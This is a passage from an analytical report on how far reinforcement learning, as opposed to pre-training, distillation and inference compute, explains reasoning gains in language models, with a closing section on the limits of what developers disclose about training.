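Distillation gave the opposite result from RL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues infer that a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning patterns that the student would not have found by itself. This fits their view of RL, in which a model practises only on its own answers. The result doesn't show where the teacher got those patterns, which could have come from R1's own extensive RL training.

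### A thousand worked examples

A second argument for elicitation is that very little training can produce a reasoning model. In the s1 project (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with worked chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. They used no RL, and the resulting model was capable at competition mathematics.

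Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, the whole set would contain 10 million tokens, about a millionth of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run. That is enough to teach a style of working but surely not much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. Yang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, covers sample-efficient reasoning and then discusses pre-training as the foundation of capability.

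The s1 result shows that a model can learn to reason at length with little training once another model can do so. It is weaker evidence about RL than it looks, because the starting model already had post-training and the training examples came from a reasoning model, which had to acquire the skill somehow.

### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy even when the rewards don't favour correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only the right format by 13.8.

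A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any gains from training on it must have come from abilities the model already had. Researchers have offered several explanations of how this happens.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's limit on increases in a token's probability, which developers often set at 20%. A token that starts at 10% reaches the limit at 12%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it, since 20% more would be 108%. A matching limit on decreases applies to both. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but only the decreases can be cut short for the common token, so on balance its probability rises. The model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of program code, which works well on these problems.

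Contamination is another possible explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with spurious rewards and found that they helped the Qwen model but either did little for Llama or harmed it. They also did little for a Qwen model that had already been post-trained, perhaps because it had less left to bring out.

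*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no sign of memorisation on LiveMathBench. Accuracy there rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had learned to present its answers in the expected form, and a grader would count this as better mathematics.

Contamination can't fully explain the gains, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, whose training data is public, with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens and an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. The prompts contained no problem to solve or remember, yet accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best case, though some runs with random rewards are likely to do much worse. Without the instruction, the results were very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the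 same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

*Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that random rewards help models that are already strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The studies used different prompts, models and settings, so each explanation may be right under some conditions.

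How much RL appears to improve a model depends partly on the base model's starting score, which a different prompt can raise. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the original work, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, without any training. If that means percentage points, it is nearly as much as random rewards achieved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no such examples and noticed that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. So when their 7-billion-parameter model went from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 in 150 training steps, some of that rise probably came from cleaner output rather than better reasoning. This handicap mostly disappears when the base model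 gets 256 attempts, because it needs only one well-formed correct answer.

Given these results, a rise in a Qwen model's MATH-500 score is poor evidence that RL taught the model anything. The experiments don't show that correct rewards are pointless, since R1's gains held up on a competition that took place after its training.

### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

In most of this research, nobody outside the developer knows what text the base model was pre-trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves.

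The researchers generated arithmetic word problems and measured their difficulty by the number of operations. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with RL on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

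On problems like those in pre-training, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, whatever range of problems it trained on. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. But when RL trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains were up to 42%, but they vanished when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard.

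Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had studied different tasks. Ordinary mathematics and code are well represented in pre-training, so a base model given enough attempts can already solve most of the problems it would solve after RL. RL extends what a model can solve when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

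Even the gain on the longest problems need not involve a new skill. Suppose a base model gets each operation right 60% of the time. With 128 attempts, it has about a 24% chance of solving a 12-operation problem and about a 1% chance of solving an 18-operation one. If RL on 12-operation problems raises its accuracy to 90% per operation, it solves an 18-operation problem on 15% of single attempts and almost certainly within 128. RL has made the model more reliable at operations it could already do, and as a result the model can solve problems it almost never solved before. These descriptions are compatible, and much of the dispute comes from applying one to single operations and the other to whole problems.

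RL needed some relevant pre-training data to build on. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the same arithmetic in two kinds of story and included only the simplest problems from the second kind in the pre-training data. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL could not extend the model's skill to the second kind of story. When they made up 1%, or 100 million of 10 billion tokens, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60% on pass@128. Adding a mid-training stage between pre-training and RL also beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems for the same compute, so some of the gains people credit to RL may depend on mid-training, which few of them mention.

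### A scaling law across both stages

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how much the value of RL depends on the pre-training before it. They used chess, where a program can check every move and researchers can read the probability a model gives to each legal move.

The researchers removed every game that passed through a position in the chess puzzles used later, then pre-trained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the remaining records of human games from the website Lichess. Next they fine-tuned the models on synthetic chains of thought that listed possible continuations as sequences of moves, without any words. Finally they ran GRPO on the puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. This last stage covered 36 combinations of pre-training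 and RL, with models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

Over the range they could afford, each run's pass@1 rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. Khatri and colleagues' S-curve has a stretch like this before it flattens. Shen and colleagues then predicted the height and slope of each line from pre-training alone:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

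Here C is the RL compute in FLOP, and 20 stands for a reference level of 10²⁰. L is the model's loss after pre-training, its average error in predicting moves in games it had not seen. f gives the score at the reference level and rises as the loss falls. g gives the points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score. It grows with the logarithm of T, the number of pre-training tokens, and more weakly with the logarithm of N, the number of parameters.

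Suppose a briefly pre-trained model scores 30% at the reference level of RL compute and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a model pre-trained for longer scores 36% and gains 5. With a hundredth of the reference compute, they score 22% and 26%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 6 as both receive more RL. The improvement during this stage can't be credited to RL alone, because the same increase in RL raises the score of the model with more pre-training by 10 points and the other's by 8.

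The rank correlation between pre-training loss and the score after RL was 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest, so differences in base-model quality showed more clearly after more RL. The score gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of pre-training tokens. In the fitted curves, ten times as many pre-training tokens raised that gain by about 1.7 points. Only the 20-million-parameter models came near their performance ceiling under RL, and for them pre-training loss also predicted the height of that ceiling.

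Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When model size grows with the budget, their formula gives a gentler rise, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. RL does little for a poorly pre-trained model, and further pre-training helps less once a model is well pre-trained. Scores are almost flat near the best split, so the exact shares matter little.

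### Moves that were almost absent

Those shares are for pass@1. Pass@16 rose with RL in the 20-million-parameter model, but in the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, so more pre-training was often a better use of compute. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, and on its own would suggest that RL only made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

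To test whether RL only sharpens a model's existing preferences, Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities that one 50-million-parameter model gave to moves before and after RL. Pure sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results, so preferences of 60% and 40% might become 69% and 31%, but the order of the moves stays the same. The best fit of this kind, with one power for all positions, accounted for only about 17% of the change RL made.

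The effect of RL depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which sharpening alone could not do. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These two effects push pass@16 in opposite directions, so it can stay flat even when the model changes substantially.

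"Almost absent" overstates the rarity of a move with a probability just under 5%. In sixteen attempts, the model would make the move at least once more than half the time, so Yue and colleagues would say that the model already had it. But a puzzle often requires several moves. If three moves in a row each have a 5% probability, the model would make all three in only about one of 8,000 attempts. A model that learned to prefer all three would solve a puzzle it had almost never solved before.

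RL had a similarly limited effect on the models' chains of thought. It improved the search they already did, leading them to consider more and better candidate moves, but they did not look further ahead and rarely found full solutions that needed a long line of play.

Shen and colleagues then checked the scaling law on language. They pre-trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text, and applied the same fine-tuning and RL to 14 checkpoints from that run. Again, lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope grew with the number of pre-training tokens. This makes the law less likely to be specific to chess. But the check used a single model size and measured only pass@1, so it doesn't support the finding about rare moves, which rests on one small chess model.

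### From small models to frontier ones

RL seems most likely to bring out existing abilities when the problems resemble the pre-training data, the training set is small enough for the model to see each problem many times, and the model gets hundreds of attempts at each test problem. Yue and colleagues' experiments met all these conditions. RL seems most likely to add abilities when a task combines familiar steps into longer sequences and the developer supplies problems of graded difficulty, so that the model always earns some reward. Shen and colleagues mention two other groups whose results fit this pattern. Yuan and colleagues found that RL combined existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

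These effects probably run in the same direction in much larger models, because a better base model earns more of the rewards that RL learns from, but their size is harder to predict. When Shen and colleagues fitted their law without the 680-million-parameter models and then predicted those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times the error for the smaller sizes. That prediction covered little more than a threefold increase in size, while frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Chess also has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, allows exact checking and requires no knowledge of the world.

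RL could add more or less to frontier models than it did in these experiments, depending on the task. A frontier base model has been trained on far more mathematics and code than the models tested, which leaves RL less room to extend its abilities on standard short problems. Long agent tasks leave more room, because few texts record every command, error message and change of plan in hours of work on a software project, though many describe the individual steps. Zhang and colleagues found that RL did extend models' abilities on tasks that combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. So RL probably contributes more to what frontier models can do as agents than to their scores on competition mathematics, even though most of the early evidence for RL came from mathematics.

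## Whether a gain can be divided among causes that depend on one another

Even someone with the complete training recipe can't always assign each cause of a capability gain one correct percentage, because the causes can depend on each other. Shen and colleagues' chess models gained more from RL when they had more pre-training, and long chains of thought help a model much more after RL has taught it to use them. A developer that kept all its data, code and intermediate models could rerun any stage of training with one ingredient changed, which outsiders can't do, but the effect it measured could still depend on the other ingredients.

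### Main effects and interactions

The simplest comparison has two causes, each present or absent, which makes four combinations. Here the causes are RL and a large token budget. The table gives the gain for each combination in percentage points on MATH level 5, using Ord's figures for two Claude models.

| | Few tokens | Many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 (starting point) | x |
| After RL | 6 | 34 |

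Ord had no result for the older model with a large budget, so x is hypothetical.

RL adds 6 points when tokens are few and 34 − x when they are many, and its main effect is the average of the two. Tokens add x points before RL and 28 after it, and their main effect is the average of those. The interaction is how much one cause's effect changes when the other is present. For RL this is (34 − x) − 6, or 28 − x, and it is the same for tokens.

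If x is 28, there is no interaction. RL adds 6 points and tokens add 28 whichever comes first, so there is no reason to dispute Ord's split. If x is smaller, 28 − x points appear only when the model has both, so no experiment can show that they belong to one cause rather than the other.

### Two orders and their average

Ord's split adds RL first and tokens second. Adding tokens first credits inference with x and RL with 34 − x. One compromise is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. With two causes it equals the main effect:

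RL = (6 + 34 − x)/2 = (40 − x)/2

inference = (28 + x)/2

| x | RL first: RL / inference | Tokens first: RL / inference | Average: RL / inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 28 | 34 / 0 | 20 / 14 |
| 6 | 6 / 28 | 28 / 6 | 17 / 17 |
| 10 | 6 / 28 | 24 / 10 | 15 / 19 |
| 28 | 6 / 28 | 6 / 28 | 6 / 28 |

If the older model gains nothing from extra tokens, inference gets 82% of the credit when it is counted second, none when it is counted first, and 41% on average, all from the same four scores.

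Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide credit for better image classifiers among compute, data and algorithms. The formula relating these factors to performance was nonlinear, so its coefficients did not give each share directly. Compute received between 30% and 55% of the credit, depending on the models compared.

Shapley shares always add up to the total and treat every cause alike, but they depend on how the analyst counts the causes. Suppose RL and long answers together produce a gain of 30 points, and neither produces any gain alone. Each gets 15 points. If the analyst instead lists RL's practice problems and its answer checker as separate causes, both indispensable, each of the three causes gets 10 points. RL's share rises from 15 to 20, although the model has not changed.

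The method also needs a result for every combination of causes, and each additional cause doubles the number of combinations. To divide progress in pre-training among data, algorithms and compute, a developer would have to train eight base models. At Bengio and colleagues' estimate of $500 million for a frontier run, that could cost up to $4 billion.

### How large x might be

Measuring x itself would be much cheaper. An evaluator would give the older model about 30 times its usual number of tokens, perhaps by sampling 30 answers to each question and returning the most common one, or by telling the model to keep checking its work. The fairest value of x is the gain from whichever method works best, so someone who later found a better method could raise x without changing the model.

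Experiments on other models support different conclusions. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that uses more compute on a base model without further training. The method samples an answer, rewrites parts of it, and favours versions the base model rates as more probable. On a single attempt, it did about as well as a leading RL method and sometimes better, which would make x large.

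*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same sampling method to three base models and found much smaller gains. Sampling added 2.35 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Across four model-benchmark pairs, RL scored about 5 to 14 points higher than sampling. A stronger RL run would leave a wider gap, so the two results may not conflict.

One AIME result from that work also shows how much x depends on the baseline. The sampling method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6% to 13.8%, a gain of about four points. But always choosing the most probable next token, which takes no extra compute, gave 13.3%. Measured against that baseline, x is less than half a point.

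*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that non-reasoning models stayed behind reasoning models even with large inference budgets. That shows only that x is smaller than the total gain. In DeepSeek's test, voting over 64 answers added about four points to GPT-4o's AIME score. None of these experiments used the Claude models Ord examined, but most suggest an x of a few points. If x were 3, averaging the orders would give RL 18.5 points and inference 15.5, a nearly even split rather than 82% for inference.

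Ord estimated the cell for RL with few tokens from a line fitted to the newer model's results, but an evaluator can measure something similar by making a reasoning model skip its thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) did this and had the model produce several short answers in parallel. This matched the accuracy of ordinary thinking in a seventh of the waiting time. "Many tokens" can therefore mean one long chain of thought or many short answers, and RL may interact differently with each.

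### Points, log-odds and task length

Even with all four cells measured, the answer depends on the unit. Percentage points are the usual choice, but gains can also be measured in log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a model that answers a share p of questions correctly. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose each of two improvements alone multiplies the odds by 4, and both together multiply them by 16.

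| | Neither | Either one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Harder test | 5% | 17% | 46% |

On the easier test, each improvement adds 30 points alone but the two add only 44 together, so they seem partly redundant. On the harder test, each adds 12 alone and the two add 41 together, so they seem to reinforce each other. Measured in log-odds, the improvements do not interact on either test. An analyst who adds them one at a time and counts points would credit whichever came first with 68% of the gain on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. In log-odds, the first improvement accounts for half the gain on both tests.

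Task length raises the same problem. If RL lengthens a model's time horizon from one hour to two, and a bigger token budget then lengthens it to eight, RL contributed one of the seven extra hours (14%) or one of the three doublings (33%), depending on the unit. Doublings are the more natural unit for a quantity that has grown exponentially, but choosing them is still a convention.

Whether there is any acceleration to explain can depend on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, the pace of progress nearly doubled from April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Developers have not focused their RL on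 conditions like these. However, the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

### Which earlier model to start from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to results from more than 200 language models and used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predicting text. A gain is measured from a starting point, and their table covers several for the progress up to GPT-3. The share due to scale is the sum of their figures for parameters and data, and the share due to algorithms is the sum of their two efficiency figures.

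| Starting model | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, a later recurrent design (2016) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 (2018) | 93% | 7% |

All three rows can be right. An analyst who starts from a transformer has already banked the benefit of inventing it.

The share credited to algorithms also depends on the unit of measurement. Over all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute between 5% and 40% of the improvement to algorithms. They also estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute in use grew about a million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth. Their "algorithms" also include better data, whose effect their formula cannot separate.

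Whether models show any progress over time can depend on the baseline they are compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because transformers pull further ahead of LSTMs as compute increases. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, the advantage stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

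### Compute-equivalent gain

Analysts often use the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements across benchmarks, as Ho and Berg did for the two Claude models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the compute needed to match that model's performance without the improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the improvement shifts the whole curve of scores against compute to the left by that factor.

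This common unit makes very different changes comparable. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing among several answers. Most had gains above 5 and some above 20, though any extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original run cost. Many of the figures are lower bounds because the survey relied on published results.

But a compute-equivalent gain can vary widely between tasks. The training that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Epoch AI found a smaller spread for reasoning, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Very large gains may also refer to training runs that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text. *The nature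 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that changes such as RL can't really be quantified as efficiency. That seems too strong for mathematics scores, which rise with pre-training, but reasonable for behaviour that more pre-training would never teach.

The factor also changes with scale unless the two curves are parallel. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. A single factor is incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

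One also cannot simply multiply the factors for separate improvements to get their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small transformer one at a time. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7 times over the LSTM for the modern design, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. For the changes made since the first transformers, the predicted factor was 3.55 and the measured factor was 1.33, although another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7. They attribute the gap to the parts of a design being suited to one another. An engine from a Ford Model T would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so swapping it in makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

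### When one stage replaces another

RL and long answers seem to depend on each other, but other causes duplicate each other's effects. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) pre-trained five models with between 6.4 billion and 77.8 billion parameters on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They then let the models use retrieval from the same collection while answering. A search system found relevant passages, a second model ranked them, and the best ones went into the context.

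On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, retrieval improved scores as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 4.86 on average. The factor was 7.2 for the second-smallest model but only 2.9 for the largest, and the 2.9 comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any model trained in the study. About 14% of the MMLU questions appeared in the collection, but removing the documents that contained them made little difference to the scores, so leaked questions do not explain the result.

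Retrieval raised the smallest model from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest from 76.3% to 81.9%. Going from the smallest model without retrieval to the largest with it gains about 33 points. Retrieval accounts for 36% of that gain if it is added before the increase in model size, and 17% if it is added after. The interaction is negative because the larger model has already learned some of what retrieval would supply. An analyst could also fairly credit retrieval's share to either inference or data, because retrieval uses compute at inference time but draws on the pre-training data.

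Some causes do come apart cleanly. Fang and colleagues also tested retrieval and voting on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in all four combinations.

| MMLU score | One answer | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.6% | 75.3% |
| Retrieval | 77.7% | 81.0% |

Voting adds 3.7 points without retrieval and 3.3 with it, so the order in which they are added hardly matters. Voting is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.1, retrieval by 3.6, and the two together by 8.1, slightly more than their product of 7.5. The causes overlap slightly when measured in points and reinforce each other slightly when measured in compute, but either way the division is about the same. The data and recipe effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were also nearly additive in test scores, though not in compute.

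### Questions that need no convention

Much of what people want to know about Ord's 34 points doesn't require dividing them.

| Question | Answer in points |
|---|---|
| How much would the newer model lose with the old token budget? | 28 |
| How much would the older model gain from the new budget? | x |
| How much does RL add with the old budget? | 6 |
| How much does RL add with the new budget? | 34 − x |
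| How much of the 34 is due to RL? | 6, 34 − x or (40 − x)/2, by convention |

The first four answers are or could be measurements, but they don't have to sum to the total gain. If x is 10, the finished system loses 24 points without RL and 28 without the tokens. These losses total 52 points, though the gain was only 34, so reporting them as shares of the gain counts the interaction twice.

The effect of doubling one ingredient can also be estimated. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points. A developer could compare that with the effect of doubling its RL or pre-training compute, work out the cost of each, and decide where to spend next without dividing the last model's gain among its causes. These estimates hold only near the current mix of ingredients, though, since a better base model would change the return on RL.

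A question about removing an ingredient still has to state what stays fixed. An ablation removes RL and keeps the rest of the recipe the same, but a laboratory that had never used RL would have changed the rest too. It might have fine-tuned its models on worked solutions or pre-trained larger ones, and its best model would then have fallen short by less than the ablation implies. Both versions of the question have true answers, but a laboratory can run only the ablation as an experiment.

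The official assessments contain claims of both kinds. In saying "primarily", the first Key Update makes a claim about shares, which no one can check without specifying an order, a unit and a starting model. The claim that the improvements came largely without the need for larger training runs is about removing one ingredient, so an experiment could settle it.

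## What developers leave undisclosed and what outsiders can infer

Outsiders can't run that experiment on a frontier model. They work from released products, a few short documents and remarks by people in the industry. From these they can sometimes rule out an explanation, but they can rarely measure how much a single stage of training contributed.

### What developers publish

OpenAI describes the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in two documents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, is long, but its section on data and training has only three short paragraphs, one of them about older models' scores. The other document is the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires.

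| | System card, training section | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Text data | "Diverse datasets", filtered | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Synthetic data | Not stated | Made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models |
| Compute for each stage | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Used to teach reasoning; no tasks or rewards given | Not mentioned |
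| Base model | Not stated | Not "a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" |

"More than 10 trillion" tokens is the highest of only three options on the form, so it covers both DeepSeek's V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, and a model trained on twenty times as much text. The dates are more informative. OpenAI's web crawl for the model ended in May 2026, but some other data are from as late as August, within a few weeks of the release. Since pre-training takes weeks or months, the latest data were probably for post-training.

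OpenAI's statement about the base model is the closest it comes to saying that the base model is new. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) contain the same statement. Taken literally, it means that none of these models is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, but two of them could still have been built from the same unreleased base model. OpenAI's log-perplexity post, a rare disclosure, helps answer that question because it shows that GPT-5.5 has a better base model than GPT-5.2.

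Other developers are similarly brief. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, without giving proportions. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European digital policy group Open Future, found that Google's description of the data for Gemini 3 was also very short and far less detailed than the EU's template asks for.

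The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and training compute. The researchers also changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that any one developer became more secretive.

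### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, available to the EU's AI Office on request, that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and training compute. Outsiders would want most of this information, but regulators receive it in confidence. The law also doesn't require developers to break down compute by training stage, so even the AI Office may be unable to tell how much went to RL.

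The public summary, by contrast, is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, so it covers where the data came from but not how the developer used them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

OpenAI says it publishes its summaries in accordance with this obligation. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 summaries date from 30 and 29 July 2026, respectively, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began the following month. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that there was a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the better-known GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also gives each summary two letter grades. Its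 *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a method for grading summaries on how clear and consistent they are and how well they let readers understand the training process and act on what they learn. A summary could get top grades without showing how much RL improved the model.

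### Why developers withhold the rest

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

The competition argument against disclosure usually relies on trade secrecy. Open Future (2024) replies that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification when there are legitimate reasons to publish, and that open information about data makes it easier to audit models and reproduce research. This reply is persuasive for a list of data sources, but less so for the split of compute between stages, because publishing that split would show competitors where the leading company gets the best return.

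The safety argument for withholding training details is that a published recipe helps people build dangerous models. Anthropic applies a version of this argument to its own product. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it limits Claude's help with building frontier language models, including work on pre-training pipelines and chip design. Anthropic says it doesn't want to accelerate the developers most willing to break its terms of service. The restriction also hinders competitors, so outsiders can't tell which motive matters more. The inclusion of pre-training pipelines suggests that Anthropic still considers knowledge of pre-training worth protecting.

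Keeping a training recipe secret can't stop a competitor from training on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's newer system card as reporting stronger protection against unauthorised distillation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that data drives most progress and leaks through these answers, while architectural details and training settings don't. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only four months behind closed ones, and argues that catching up would be harder if the hidden details mattered most. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because competitors can also catch up by hiring each other's researchers or discovering the same tricks themselves.

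### Why two released models are hard to compare

When developers don't disclose how they trained a new model, outsiders can compare it with an older one to try to infer what changed, but usually several things changed at once.

Version numbers don't show whether a developer has pre-trained a new base model. Two names can also refer to the same weights. For example, Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the safeguards don't intervene, and about the same as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. An analyst who attributed Mythos 5's higher scores to better training would be mistaken, because the safeguards cause the difference.

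Two models built on the same base can differ before RL begins if their mid-training differed. Microsoft AI (2026) puts extra science, mathematics and code into the mid-training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 to prepare it for RL on reasoning. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that mid-training changed more than 90% of a model's weights, while RL changed about 5%, and that RL made nearly the same changes whether or not mid-training had come first. These percentages don't measure how much each stage improved the model, since a small change to the weights can have a large effect. But someone who compares only the original base with the finished model will credit RL with any gains from mid-training.

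**Distillation and synthetic data.** Training on an earlier model's outputs can make gains from RL look like gains from pre-training. Suppose a developer's first model scores 20% after pre-training and 50% after RL. The developer has it write millions of solutions and adds those that pass a check to the next model's pre-training data. The next model scores 40% after pre-training and 60% after RL. Better pre-training appears to have added 20 points, and RL appears less effective because it added 20 points instead of 30. But the new base model's 20-point gain may come from the first model's RL, and the compute for that RL isn't counted in the second model's training compute.

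OpenAI used three earlier models to make synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. It says it may also use specialised models to generate examples of reasoning and coding, but it doesn't say which stage of training used these examples. If they went into pre-training, some of the recent improvement in OpenAI's base models could come from RL on their predecessors. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no model-generated text to pre-train its model and tried to remove such text from the data it collected.

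The same transfer can happen inside the training of a single model. Interconnects AI describes how Microsoft applied RL to three specialist versions of MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned a model on their transcripts, and finished with another round of RL. An ablation that removed only the final round would understate RL's contribution, because the fine-tuning had already passed on the specialists' gains.

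**Reasoning settings.** The same model can score differently at different reasoning settings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves across levels of reasoning effort instead of single numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety tests at the lowest settings the company offers and capability tests at the highest, so the two sets of results describe the model under different conditions.

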